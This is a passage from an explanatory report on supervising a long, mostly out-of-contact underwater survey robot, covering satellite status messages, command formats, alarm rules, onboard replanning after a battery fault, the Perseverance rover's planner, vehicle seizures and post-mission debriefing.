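| Progress | One bit for each of the 80 lines, share of the current line, number of contacts in each of eight classes, second looks taken | 30 |
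| Departures from plan | Up to five, each with the clause affected, the action taken, a reason code and the measurement behind it | 50 |
| Next intention | Lines for the coming day, lines it expects to drop, time and place of the next surfacing | 30 |
| One finding | A contact's position and size, its two likeliest classes with a confidence for each, and a sonar picture of 20 by 20 pixels | 220 |
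| Signature | Proof that the message came from the vehicle | 64 |

The whole report fits into one satellite message and takes about 20 seconds. Most of the compression comes from agreeing the format in advance. The team already knows what the 31st bit means, so the vehicle can send that bit instead of the words "line 31 complete".

On day nine, the decoded message would supply the progress and battery figures for the watch officers' handover sheet. The entry under "departures from plan" would be three lines a day instead of four, with the measured current that caused the change. The entry under "next intention" would list the 13 lines that the vehicle predicts it will drop.

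The measurement matters as much as the reason. If the message gives the current's speed and direction, rather than only a code for "strong current", the team can compare it with a tide forecast. If the two disagree badly, the speed sensor may be faulty, and the vehicle may be about to drop 13 lines unnecessarily.

The day's most dramatic echo isn't always the best single finding to send, since it may be an obvious wreck that everybody would classify the same way. On day nine, when the watch officers doubt the sudden rise in boulders, a picture of a typical new "boulder" would help them more than a picture of the wreck. If the vehicle sends only contacts it has marked as doubtful, the team will never see the ones it classified confidently but wrongly. The message has room for six more findings of the same size, which the vehicle could pick at random.

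The spare room could instead carry the vehicle's track. Schneider, in a thesis on underwater networking, compressed position reports by more than 90 per cent compared with ordinary 32-bit numbers. His method combines a model of how the vehicle moves with a code that uses fewer bits for more likely positions. One position a minute for a day takes about 11.5 kilobytes uncompressed. A 90 per cent saving cuts that to 1.15 kilobytes, which fits alongside the status report.

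### Summaries of what the vehicle has seen

The team learns little about the seabed as a whole from one finding a day. Researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution have developed a way for a vehicle to choose a few pictures that represent thousands. Kaeli (2017) outlines the idea in *Do AUVs Dream of Electric Eels?*, and Kaeli and Singh give the details.

The software first reduces each picture to a histogram. It finds 1,000 distinctive points, matches the texture around each one to one of 14 stock patterns, and counts how often each pattern occurs. It then compares the new picture with a small set of summary pictures and calculates a score called surprise:

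surprise = the smallest value, over all summary pictures, of Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the share of pattern x in the new picture and q(x) its share in a summary picture. If the two histograms match, the score is zero. With only two patterns, split 50–50 in the new picture and 90–10 in the nearest summary picture, the score would be about 0.51, using natural logarithms. A picture that scores above a threshold joins the summary set. The least surprising member then merges with its nearest neighbour, and the threshold rises.

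In *Visual Summaries for Low-Bandwidth Semantic Mapping with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, by Kaeli, Leonard and Singh, the vehicle waits to send its first picture until the threshold has stopped changing, which suggests that the vehicle is over consistent ground. It then sends a picture about every 15 minutes, choosing one that differs from those already sent and represents enough of the others. The standard method could drop a picture from the summary after the vehicle had spent 15 minutes sending it, so here a picture stays in the summary once sent. Every other picture takes the label of the summary picture it most resembles, and the vehicle sends these labels with its positions to give the operator a map.

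Kaeli and Singh tried this on 2,800 pictures an AUV had taken in the Stellwagen Bank marine sanctuary in 2003, simulating the transmission. The software chose nine pictures, which a person could group into five kinds of seabed (sand, mud, rubble, piled boulders and lone boulders on sand). The piled boulders lay along the tops of ridges.

The compression is easy to overstate. Reducing 2,800 pictures to nine is a ratio of about 311 to one. Kaeli and Singh also give a ratio of almost 30,000 to one, but this appears to describe the table of differences between pictures, which has about 30,600 times as many entries for 2,800 pictures as for 16 summary pictures. Neither ratio measures the number of bytes sent, and Kaeli's later article gives no ratio.

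The method has a more serious weakness for teams looking for wrecks. A wreck looks like almost nothing else on the seabed, so a picture of one represents few others and the vehicle is unlikely to send it. Kaeli and Singh acknowledge this bias and suggest mapping the surprise scores. In a sonar survey over a crashed aeroplane, their software grouped the wreck with rocky ground, but its surprise score stood out from those around it. Kaeli's article describes a different detector, which looks for patches that differ from their surroundings and then keeps those that are rare across the whole survey. On sonar data from the search for Air France flight 447, it picked out the wreckage along with many rock formations. He gives no false-alarm rate. Kaeli, Packard and colleagues later put the summaries in a database to improve the vehicle's own perception and planning (*Online Summaries as a Framework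 for Perception and Planning*, 2019).

Kaeli bases his argument about trust on the fact that a robot attaches no meaning to its data. It has "Class 1" and "Class 2", and a person decides that one is rocky and the other sandy. He argues that as people convey more of this meaning to the vehicle, they can trust it more to react sensibly on its own, but a slow link slows this process. He also thinks a simple rule, such as resurveying a set number of oddities on each line, would increase trust because people could follow the vehicle's behavior more easily. This is plausible, but he reports no measurements of trust. A neat map could also raise an operator's trust even when its labels are wrong, so seeing more of the robot's results may not help the operator judge when to trust it.

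Thornton and colleagues have sent summaries like these from a real vehicle. In September 2023 their AUV took 4,007 pictures (140 gigabytes) over a seagrass meadow off the English coast. After it surfaced, its computer reduced 1,500 of the pictures to 16 numbers each and chose 16 representative ones, each compressed to under 2 kilobytes. The summary filled 51 satellite messages (102 kilobytes) and was about 1.4 million times smaller than the original data. It took 11 minutes to prepare and about 17 to send. People then labelled the 16 pictures, and software on shore used those labels to classify all 1,500 pictures.

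This lets people choose their categories after seeing the seabed, or apply two sets of categories to the same data. But the researchers trained the software on an earlier survey of the same meadow, and they say heavy compression loses fine texture. They give no error rate for the finished map.

At 2 kilobytes a picture, the invented survey could send a small image of each of a day's 48 contacts in 16 minutes. The link is therefore fast enough, at least on a good day, for people to see every contact. But somebody would still have to look at them all, and a sonar image that small may not be enough to tell a boulder from wreckage. If one contact in five is doubtful, sending only those takes about three minutes and leaves time for a random sample of the others. People can review the full set after the vehicle returns.

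### Short commands from the team

Messages to the vehicle can be much smaller than messages from it. NemeSys, an AUV built at the University of Florida, uses 100-bit commands. The first four bits name a pattern of movement, such as a circle, a spiral or the parallel lines of a survey. Up to six eight-bit numbers then set details such as speed, depth and line spacing. Padding brings the instruction to 56 bits, and 16 extra bits let the vehicle correct any two errors. The remaining bits mark the start and end of the command.

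Abdullah and colleagues describe this as encoding the operator's intent, but it is closer to calling one of Miller's plays, because the packet specifies a square flown at 20 metres but not the reason for flying it. If an obstacle blocks one side, the vehicle has no stated purpose to help it choose what to do instead.

They designed the commands for a magnetoelectric antenna, which sends very low-frequency signals through water and, according to earlier work they cite, reaches 36 kilobits a second and a range of 730 metres. None of their tests of NemeSys used that link:

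| Test | What happened | How the command arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The vehicle widened a wreck survey, changed from a helix to a square around a wellhead, and changed from a square to a circle around an underwater data centre | Software passed it straight to the simulated vehicle |
| Laboratory tank, 1.5 metres deep | The real vehicle changed depth on command, settling in about five seconds to within 3 centimetres | Software passed it to the onboard computer |
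| Freshwater springs, 1 to 15 metres deep | The real vehicle followed set paths, including a rectangle | The vehicle triggered a script stored before the dive |

The headline result, a switch to new behaviour in under 50 milliseconds, is the total planning time divided by the number of waypoints. Planning a circle with 36 waypoints took up to 1.62 seconds on a desktop-class processor. That delay hardly matters to a survey team that waits a day between messages, but the tests don't show that an operator can redirect the vehicle with messages sent through water.

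The format could still be useful over other links. Even at 10 bytes a second, a 100-bit command takes just over a second to send. A survey team could number the clauses of its order and send a clause number with a new value, for example to reduce the overlap between strips from 20 per cent to 5. However, the packet has no room for a signature, since a standard one is 64 bytes, about five times the size of the whole command. Without a signature, a stranger with a transmitter could send false commands, and error correction would not prevent this because it only protects against noise.

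### Neglect tolerance

Even with a good command format, the team still has to work out how often to send commands. The best-known measure of this in robotics comes from Crandall and Goodrich at Brigham Young University. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, they plotted a robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it. A robot under manual control does very well until the operator looks away, and then its curve drops almost vertically. A fully autonomous robot has a lower but flat curve, and a robot that follows waypoints lies between the two.

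Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, took two quantities from such curves. Neglect time is the average time people can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long they then need to restore its best performance, including time to work out what it has been doing. Together they make up the robot's neglect tolerance. Neglect time shrinks if people demand better performance or the surroundings become more cluttered.

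The two times give an upper limit on how many similar robots one person can manage, known as fan-out:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If a robot can work usefully for six minutes before it needs two minutes of attention, the operator can attend to three others during those six minutes, so one operator can handle at most four robots.

Applied to the survey, with 23 hours of silence and a one-hour window, the formula gives 24 vehicles per person. A survey should not be staffed on that figure, because the windows would have to run around the clock and most of the work happens outside them, when people check contacts and argue about changes. If each vehicle takes six hours of attention a day, the formula gives four vehicles for someone working 24 hours a day. Someone working eight hours could manage one.

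Crandall and Goodrich compare neglect to a time delay that an operator introduces voluntarily by turning to another robot. The survey team's delay is compulsory, so even with a longer working day, the team couldn't turn back to the robot early when performance drops. It may also be unable to restore performance, since attention can't bring back a sunk vehicle or a missed season.

A smooth curve also describes performance over minutes better than over weeks. The vehicle might classify contacts well for six days and then fail abruptly when its sonar develops a fault. Averaging many such missions would produce a gradual decline that matches none of them. Crandall and colleagues' average also assumes that conditions stay similar from one cycle to the next, but by the third week of a survey the battery may be weaker and the currents different. Their formula also requires that robots don't affect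 one another, so it doesn't apply to vehicles that share a recovery ship.

A more useful figure for a long mission is how much work a fault could spoil between windows. A fault that begins at a random moment runs for 12 hours on average before the next surfacing. At four lines a day, it spoils two lines on average and four at worst, provided the status message reveals it. If the message doesn't, the fault could spoil every remaining line. So the team may gain more from one well-chosen field in the daily report than from a vehicle that can tolerate longer neglect.

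### When silence should raise an alarm

Sometimes no report arrives. Suppose, as in the watch handover, that a healthy vehicle misses one contact in ten for harmless reasons such as high waves. If the team raises an alarm at every miss, it should expect 21 × 0.1, or 2.1, false alarms over the mission, with an 89 per cent chance of at least one. If it waits for two misses in a row, it should expect only 0.2 false alarms, because there are 20 pairs of consecutive days, each with a 0.1 × 0.1 chance of two misses. However, waiting delays the alarm by a day when the vehicle is really in trouble.

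| Rule | False alarms in 21 days | Added delay after a real loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every miss | 2.1 | None |
| Alarm after two misses in a row | 0.2 | One day |
| Alarm after three in a row | 0.02 | Two days |
| Vehicle tries again six hours after a miss; alarm if that fails too | 0.2 | Six hours |

How much a day's delay matters depends on what has gone wrong. A disabled vehicle floating in a current of 0.25 metres per second drifts about 22 kilometres in a day. If nobody knows the current's direction, the search area is about 1,500 square kilometres after one day and four times that after two. A day's delay matters much less if the vehicle is lying on the seabed.

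The earlier estimates put the chance of loss at 5 per cent after one miss and 36 per cent after two. Starting a search now gains a day if the vehicle is lost and wastes a search if it isn't. Searching after the first miss therefore makes sense only if the day gained is worth at least about 20 times the cost of a search. After the second miss, it needs to be worth only about 1.8 times that cost.

After one missed message, the team can check the satellite service and the weather, call in the battery engineer, and ask whether a ship is free. These steps take only some phone calls. Sending a ship is expensive and can wait until a second message is missed.

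Trying again after six hours looks like the best rule in the table and would add only about two hours at the surface over the whole mission, but the calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. A storm that blocks the signal at 06:00 may well still be blowing at noon. Retrying helps most when misses come from brief problems, such as a wave over the antenna. The results also depend heavily on the 10 per cent miss rate. At 20 per cent, raising an alarm at every miss gives 4.2 false alarms, and waiting for two misses gives 0.8. A team should measure its own miss rate during the shorter trials before choosing a rule.

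### What operators add when they step in

When the report arrives, the team still has to decide whether to change anything. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied what people contribute when they can intervene at any time. They used robots that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had entered in the Subterranean Challenge, a US military-funded contest to find objects in tunnels and caves.

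Only 12 of the study's 16 missions form a controlled comparison. The other four were hour-long cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. People steered robots by hand for only 3.6 per cent of the time in those runs, which led the researchers to ask how much the operator was needed.

In the 12 new missions, two expert operators worked with three or four ground robots on an outdoor course containing 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. Each mission lasted 30 minutes. In half of them, the operator could redirect or drive the robots. In the rest, the robots explored on their own, though the operator still confirmed the objects they reported and safety staff could stop them. Even these robots had more human help than a submerged AUV does.

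With an operator in control, the teams found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues give 81 for the autonomous teams, but their detailed results include two objects that came after time ran out, which leaves 79. The matched pairs show where the difference arose:

| Course and operator | With operator control | Robots alone, within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
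| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **90** | **79** |

Seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair of runs on course 2. An added obstacle had created a narrow gap, and the autonomous robots failed to reach much of the ground beyond it. In the matching run, the operator helped them through. In the other autonomous run on that course, the robots found as many objects as the team with an operator. The operator helped mostly by rescuing robots on one bad run and made little difference on the ordinary ones.

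Operators also helped by sending robots to promising areas. Their teams covered about 11 per cent more ground and made their first find in 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds. They had two safety incidents compared with three, too few to draw a firm conclusion from.

Stepping in also had drawbacks. Operators directing robots took longer to look at reported objects (1 minute 43 seconds against 1 minute 8 seconds) and to submit them (1 minute 41 seconds against 31 seconds). They also rated the work as more demanding. In one pair on course 3, the robots alone found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner. One operator recalled an earlier cave run, outside the experiment, in which people took over because they lacked confidence in the robots, and caused them to roll over and damage their hardware.

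With only two operators and six pairs of runs, the totals could easily have come out differently. Each operator also did the controlled run before the autonomous run on the same layout, so some of the quicker confirmations may have come from having seen the objects before. Both operators knew the system extremely well, and a less practised person might have helped less or done more harm.

After watching the robots work alone, the operators reported trusting them more, though they still found some of their behaviour hard to understand. One concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

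The survey team has more reason to follow that advice, because it can't watch what happens after a correction. If the vehicle has merely chosen a different order of lines than a surveyor would have, the team should probably leave it alone. The team should step in when the vehicle is breaking a limit, when it keeps repeating something that doesn't work, or when people have information the vehicle can't get, such as a new closure of part of the area.

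The team should also prepare most corrections before the window opens. An hour is enough to read a status report and check a decision against it, but not to start debating the overlap between sonar strips. A correction can also carry a condition, because it may be out of date soon after it arrives. "Reduce the overlap to 5 per cent while the measured current stays above half your speed" still works if the current drops an hour after the dive. With a plain instruction to reduce the overlap, the vehicle would keep risking gaps in the chart unnecessarily until the next morning.

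## What the robot decides alone when the plan fails

A conditional correction covers only the changes the team foresaw. When something else goes wrong between windows, the vehicle has to respond using its order, its sensors and a stored model of how it should behave. The software first compares the expected state with the observed state and looks for a cause. It then chooses a contingency rule or makes a new plan, checks that choice against its limits, and records the reason.

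### A battery fault on day nine

This example uses the invented survey again, but without the strong current. At 06:00 on day nine the vehicle has finished 32 of its 80 lines. Its battery is at 70 per cent and is expected to be at 21 per cent on recovery, just above the 20 per cent limit. The vehicle dives at 07:00, and its battery then drains 20 per cent faster than planned.

On a survey line the vehicle should use 0.16 percentage points of charge an hour, but it now uses 0.192. After one hour the gap is 0.03 points, which is probably too small to tell from noise in the battery gauge. If the software reacts only when the gap reaches 0.3 points, it will take nine and a half hours, until about 16:30. A threshold of 0.1 would shorten that to three hours but cause more false alarms.

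The software then has to find the cause, which could be weed round the propeller, a faulty circuit, a weak battery cell or the gauge itself. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) points out that an energy shortfall may have no single activity to blame, because many activities draw on the battery at different times. The planning tool it describes lists every energy user up to a chosen moment, largest first, so that planners can see what they might change. The AUV could keep a similar list and also stop its motor for a minute as a test. If the extra drain disappears, the motor or propeller is the likely cause. The AUV could then run the propeller backwards for a few seconds to throw off any weed. Suppose reversing the propeller doesn't help.

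The number of lines the vehicle must skip depends on what is causing the extra drain. Suppose that on a normal line the electronics use a quarter of the power, the sonar a quarter and the motor half. If the vehicle changes nothing, it will reach the recovery point with about 11 per cent of its charge. It can save energy by skipping a line and hanging in mid-water for those five hours with the motor and sonar off. If the cause is a fouled propeller, the extra drain stops whenever the motor does, so each skipped line saves 0.76 percentage points of charge and the vehicle must skip 12. If the cause is a faulty circuit, the extra drain continues while the vehicle rests, so each skipped line saves only 0.6 points and the vehicle must skip 15.

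By the time the vehicle finishes the line it is on, it has 46 left, of which 26 are ordinary and 20 are in the cable corridor. The order gives 3 points for an ordinary line and 10 for a corridor line. Leaving out second looks, its choices compare like this:

| Choice on the afternoon of day 9 | Ordinary lines still run | Corridor lines still run | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort: surface and wait for the ship | 0 | 0 | 0 |
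| Keep to numbered order and stop 12 lines early | 26 | 8 | 158 |
| Drop 12 ordinary lines and rest instead | 14 | 20 | 242 |
| Slow down by 13 per cent and drop 6 ordinary lines | 20 | 20 | 260 |
| Surface at once to ask, then slow down | 20, one of them incomplete | 20 | About 259 |

Slowing down works well because the power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. At 87 per cent of normal speed, the motor needs about a third less power. Each line takes five and three-quarter hours instead of five, and the vehicle returns with just over 20 per cent of its energy left.

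The priorities rule out the second row, which maps as many lines as the third but loses most of the corridor. They are also a reason to run the corridor next instead of last. If the fault has a 2 per cent chance of ending the mission each day, the vehicle's chance of finishing the corridor is about 89 per cent if it runs those lines first and 79 per cent if it runs them last.

Aborting scores nothing because the order gives no points for bringing the vehicle home. If the team had valued the vehicle at 1,000 points, aborting would be better once carrying on raised the chance of losing it by more than 26 percentage points. A team that cares about its vehicle should assign it a point value, or the planner will treat it as worthless whenever the battery is above its limit.

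Surfacing to ask takes about two hours and means climbing through any traffic overhead. The answer would help little that afternoon, because even at full speed the extra drain before the next window is about half the energy of one line, and the team can easily reverse a decision to slow down. So the vehicle should slow down, head for the corridor and report at 06:00. Asking first makes more sense before an irreversible step, such as dropping an emergency weight, after which the vehicle can't dive again.

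Before adopting the new plan, the software checks it against every limit in the order, including the daily surfacing, which now falls in the middle of some lines. It then records the measurement, the suspected cause and the options it rejected. The rejected options help the team most, because someone ashore may know that the sonar works badly at low speed.

### Rules, replanning and changing the goals

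A fixed contingency rule might tell the vehicle to drop the ordinary lines farthest from the corridor whenever its forecast charge falls below 20 per cent. People can predict exactly what such a rule will do, but they have to foresee each problem, write a response to it, and check for conflicts between rules. For example, a leak rule that sends the vehicle up will eventually conflict with a traffic rule that keeps it down. The battery rule would also score 242 points here instead of 260, because its writer didn't think of slowing the vehicle down.

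With replanning, the goals stay fixed and the software searches for another way to reach them. The team no longer has to list every fault, but its goals, points and limits have to be complete, because the software can choose any plan they don't rule out. If the sonar needs a minimum speed, for example, the limits have to include it.

Goal reasoning goes further and lets the robot add, drop or replace goals. Suppose the vehicle finds a deep trench across the corridor on day 15. A replanner would still map all 20 corridor lines, since they earn the most points. Goal-reasoning software, given the stated purpose of finding a safe cable route, might drop the corridor as useless and map another route, which could save the season. But if the trench is a sonar error, the vehicle will return without the part of the chart that the client wanted most.

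To delegate this much, the team has to state the mission's purpose, name the goals the vehicle may give up, and specify what evidence the vehicle needs before giving one up. The team also has to be ready to answer for any goal the vehicle adopts without a person's approval.

### Sixteen schedules a day on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover regularly replans its own activities, using an onboard planner that began scheduling them in October 2023. Before then, controllers gave each activity a fixed start time and a generous allowance of time and energy. The rover has to warm its motors and instruments before using them, and Martian temperatures are hard to predict, so the allowances often left it idle.

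*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) lists the events that trigger a new schedule: the start of a plan, waking from sleep, an activity that fails or is blocked, an activity that ends well before or after its scheduled time, and a timer. The planner then places activities one by one and never moves one it has already placed. This can miss a better schedule, but it keeps computing time short.

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, or Martian days. It had run its scheduling process 10,688 times, about 16 times a sol, and completed 11,864 activities. Chien (2026) reports more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025 in the abstract of a later talk with the same title.

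The rover's planner decides when activities run and, within limits, whether optional ones run at all. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how JPL reassured its scientists that they still controlled what their activities contained and the hours in which they could run. Planners on Earth are also not allowed to let the battery fall below 40 per cent. In an informal JPL analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the required ones. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* had earlier forecast that the planner could cut energy use by up to 20 per cent and finish some science campaigns in 25 per cent fewer days, but the later figures don't test that forecast.

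Separate software on the rover, called AEGIS, comes closer to choosing goals. During or just after a long drive, it picks targets in wide-angle images for a chemical instrument to examine, without waiting for instructions from Earth.

Neither Chien nor Waldram counts how often people overruled a schedule, but both report that no fault forced controllers back to the old method. Controllers returned to it only around solar conjunction, when the Sun disrupts communication, and, according to Waldram, for a software update. This is a good record, though it comes from the laboratory that built the planner. People also wrote a new plan every 1.7 sols on average, so they could correct a poor result without overruling the schedule.

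Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system up to early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six concerned failed activities. In one case a flaw in the planner contributed to an activity missing its place in the schedule, and in another the rover rejected a plan file after controllers activated it in an unusual way. Several more came from heating calculations on Earth, and the team caught most problems before they reached the rover.

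The planner also made a new kind of mistake possible. The old allowances protected the start of a drive, but now an earlier activity that runs late can delay the drive past its last permitted start, so operators have to give that activity a cut-off time. A survey team that moves from a fixed timetable to replanning would need to look for similar protections that nobody had written down.

### What ocean vehicles have decided alone

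Ocean vehicles have worked in much greater isolation, but their public records contain less about their decisions. Autosub3 found its own way back after striking the ice under Pine Island Glacier. Its engineers kept an unusually thorough fault log, but it doesn't record how many choices the vehicle made or how many were good.

Vehicles that stay out longer may make fewer decisions themselves. The US Navy glider that China seized in 2016 was following a route its operators had programmed in advance, according to a Pentagon (2016) statement. The rover has made thousands of decisions with people checking every day or two, while Autosub3 has worked in real isolation for less than a day at a time. Neither record covers an unsupervised 21-day survey in which the robot replans for itself.

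More ambitious underwater software has mostly been tested only in simulators. Grimaldi, Cernicchiaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions*, used a language model to decide whether a new task should interrupt the current one, based on the battery level, the surroundings and a database of what each vehicle could do. When one of the two simulated vehicles met an unknown object, the system could consult a person or send the other vehicle for a closer look. The researchers report that every mission passed their checks. But the targets were simple shapes such as spheres and boxes, and without the structured database the model was prone to producing made-up information.

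### Safe defaults depend on the place

The AUV with the fouled propeller had time to work out a new plan. It may not have time if it springs a leak, so it also needs a default action it can take immediately. The right action depends on where it is.

In open water, the vehicle should usually surface so that it can send its position and a ship can reach it. Under an ice shelf, surfacing would press it against the ice, where it would have no satellite link and no ship could reach it. It has to go out the way it came in, so it must turn back while it still has enough charge. In a shipping lane, surfacing puts a small, low vehicle in front of ships whose crews may not see it. If its motor works, it should leave the lane at depth before surfacing.

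A rover can stop without sinking or drifting, but Chien notes that Perseverance loses charge just by being awake. A rover that stops to wait for instructions therefore also has to sleep.

The survey team can mark zones on its chart and give each zone a default action. This works only if the vehicle can locate itself. GPS signals don't reach it under water, so it estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows between surfacings. If a shipping lane is one kilometre away and the estimate could be off by two kilometres, the vehicle should behave as if it were in the lane. If the navigation system has failed, the default action has to be acceptable everywhere the vehicle might have reached. If no single action is, the team should change the survey area before launch.

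### When somebody else takes the vehicle

A vehicle waiting on the surface is also easy for strangers to pick up. Michigan Public's *China Seizes U.S. Underwater Drone From International Waters, Pentagon Says* (2016) describes how a Chinese warship arrived while the survey ship Bowditch was recovering one of two gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The warship's crew lowered a small boat, picked up the second glider and left. They acknowledged the Americans' radio requests to return it but did not comply.

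*US Demands Return of Drone Seized by Chinese* (Martinez, 2016) reports that the glider was clearly marked as US government property. China returned it four days later. According to the Pentagon, the glider had just completed its route and was on its way to the ship. Its plan hadn't failed, so better fault handling would have made no difference.

The case from 2026 is less clear, because Iran may have stopped a working US underwater vehicle or collected a broken one. On 8 September Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had trapped the vehicle at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Ali and Brock (2026), writing for Reuters in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, report that Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre AUV that its maker, Anduril, says can work for up to ten days. The Pentagon said that an older vehicle had malfunctioned more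 than a day earlier while surveying the region. Reuters could not verify Iran's version. The Indian Express' *Iran captures US underwater drone near Hormuz amid ‘biggest wave of attacks’* (2026) adds that Iran had offered no independent evidence of how it located, disabled or recovered the vehicle.

Navy officials said the vehicle had been left "dead in the water", according to Military Times' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026). If so, the main failure was in recovery, since Iran reached the vehicle before the Americans did. In 2022, nearby ships had helped the US get its drones back. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes two incidents that year in which Iranian vessels seized US surface drones and then released them under pressure from US forces. In the second, two US destroyers followed and demanded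 the drones back, according to Gambrell's *Iran briefly seizes 2 US sea drones in Red Sea amid tensions* (2022).

The lights and beacons that help an owner find a disabled vehicle also help everyone else find it. One of Iran's embassies joked that the captured AUV was "still blinking", though a joke is poor evidence about the vehicle. A vehicle could stay dark and send its position only in encrypted satellite messages, but in busy water that makes a collision more likely. The order should specify which risk to take in each area.

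The AUV could detect a seizure from movement its motor didn't cause, or from a pressure reading showing that it has left the water. Its own recovery crew, a fishing net or a sailor trying to help would produce the same readings, so its response should do no harm if the alarm is false. It can stop the propeller, send its position and lock its data. A simple way to protect the data is to encrypt each finished line so that only a key kept ashore can open it. The vehicle then can't reread those lines either, so it needs to keep short summaries for its own planning.

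Encryption doesn't protect the hardware. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Military Times that Iranian engineers could definitely copy the Dive-LD's mechanical systems, though its software had built-in defences. The Pentagon said the vehicle carried no classified sonar or radar and had collected no sensitive data. Leaving classified sensors off the vehicle may have protected more than anything it could have done after it broke down.

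### How much freedom to allow

JPL's experience is the best evidence that wider discretion helps. The first version of its planner could shift, stretch or shorten activities but had to keep them in order. Waldram writes that this version achieved much of the energy saving but constrained the plan too much. Apart from urgent fixes, JPL's highest priority after the launch was to lift these restrictions. The second version could reorder activities, lengthen drives and add optional work. In one case, it had the rover film dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

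Xu and colleagues give a more general reason to allow the robot discretion. They argue that the right balance between making progress, reducing uncertainty and saving energy changes during a mission. The robot may need better information when exploring new ground, lower power use during a long monitoring run, and wider safety margins when working near a structure. If they are right, any weights a team assigns to these goals before launch will be wrong for part of the mission. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much fixed weights reduce a mission's performance.

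The case for giving robots little discretion is that people can't foresee or test everything they will do. Chien describes how small differences in temperature, energy or the length of an activity can produce a different schedule, and how each rescheduling creates new branches. JPL could test only a limited number of these. Although it had widened the planner's freedom, it left several abilities switched off, including one that lengthened activities, because the benefit to operations didn't justify the work of testing and preparing them. Grimaldi and colleagues raise the same concern about underwater robots that add branches to their behaviour trees during a mission. They say this makes the robots more adaptable but harder for users to predict, though they don't measure how well users predict them.

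None of these works compares results and operators' predictions for the same missions run with wide and narrow discretion, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Part of the disagreement may also come from failing to separate predicting a robot's actions from predicting the outcome, which can be predictable even when the actions are not. Johnson (2016), in *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements*, designs an uncrewed aircraft that identifies ships while out of contact. He starts from the Defense Science Board's unanswered question of what operators need to understand to trust a system's "predictable outcomes". On day nine, the survey team could not have guessed that the vehicle would slow down by 13 per cent, but it could have counted on the vehicle to put the corridor first and plan to come home with at least 20 per cent of its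 charge.

Replanning within firm limits keeps that kind of predictability if the limits are complete. Goal reasoning can undermine it, for example when a vehicle abandons the corridor because it wrongly detects a trench. The survey order could reasonably allow free replanning but let the vehicle change a goal only provisionally. If the vehicle detected a trench, it could work elsewhere until the next window, then send a sonar picture and let the team decide whether to give up the corridor.

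## Receiving the findings and revising what people believe

When the recovery crew lifts the vehicle out of the water on day 21, its disk holds the sonar recordings, a log of what its software did and a list of 1,000 contacts. Contact 614, for example, is an echo that the vehicle recorded at hour 309 as a boulder, with 80 per cent confidence. Before the team can put a boulder on the chart, it needs information that this entry doesn't contain. It needs to know how far the vehicle's position estimate had drifted by then and whether the sonar was working normally. It also needs to know how often classifications made with 80 per cent confidence have been right on ground that people had already surveyed, and whether a trawler has dragged anything across the spot since.

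Re-integration of findings is how people understand what the robot did and found, check it, and revise their beliefs and plans. Most of it has to wait until the vehicle returns, because the short summaries sent during the mission leave out nearly all the evidence.

### An ordered debrief

The team can do this work in six steps, taken in order because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, arguing about whether an echo is a known wreck is a waste of time until somebody has corrected its position.

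| Step | Question | On the 21-day survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the record | Does the team have everything the vehicle recorded, unaltered? | Copy the disk, compare checksums and lock the original away |
| 2. Reconstruct the mission | What did the vehicle do, and when? | Put all the logs on one clock, correct the track and compare it with the order |
| 3. Trace the choices | Which of the vehicle's decisions shaped the data? | List dropped lines, second looks and changes of speed, with the recorded reasons |
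| 4. Check quality and gaps | Which findings hold up, and where does a blank mean empty seabed? | Review contacts, look for noisy sonar and map the ground it missed |
| 5. Reconcile with events | What has changed since the vehicle passed? | Compare the chart with storms, ship traffic, other surveys and the client's latest plans |
| 6. Revise | What does the team now believe, and what will it do differently? | Issue the chart with its doubts marked, choose a route and correct the next order |

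It helps if people write down what they expect before anybody opens the results, so that nobody can look at them and decide that they had expected them all along. NASA scientists did something like this at Haughton Crater, the Arctic site where a robot followed up a geological crew's work in 2010. *Robotic Follow-up for Human Exploration* (Fong, Bualat and colleagues) describes two competing explanations for some large blocks on the crater wall. If the blocks had slipped down from the rim, the robot's pictures should show layers in the rock. If the impact had thrown them there, the rock should look broken and jumbled.

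### Reconstructing the mission

The vehicle's devices may each keep their own time. If one clock gains a second a day and another loses a second a day, they differ by 42 seconds after three weeks. A sonar fault could then appear in the logs before the voltage drop that caused it, and someone could spend a day taking the wrong device apart. The team can correct most of the error if the vehicle compares every clock with satellite time whenever it surfaces.

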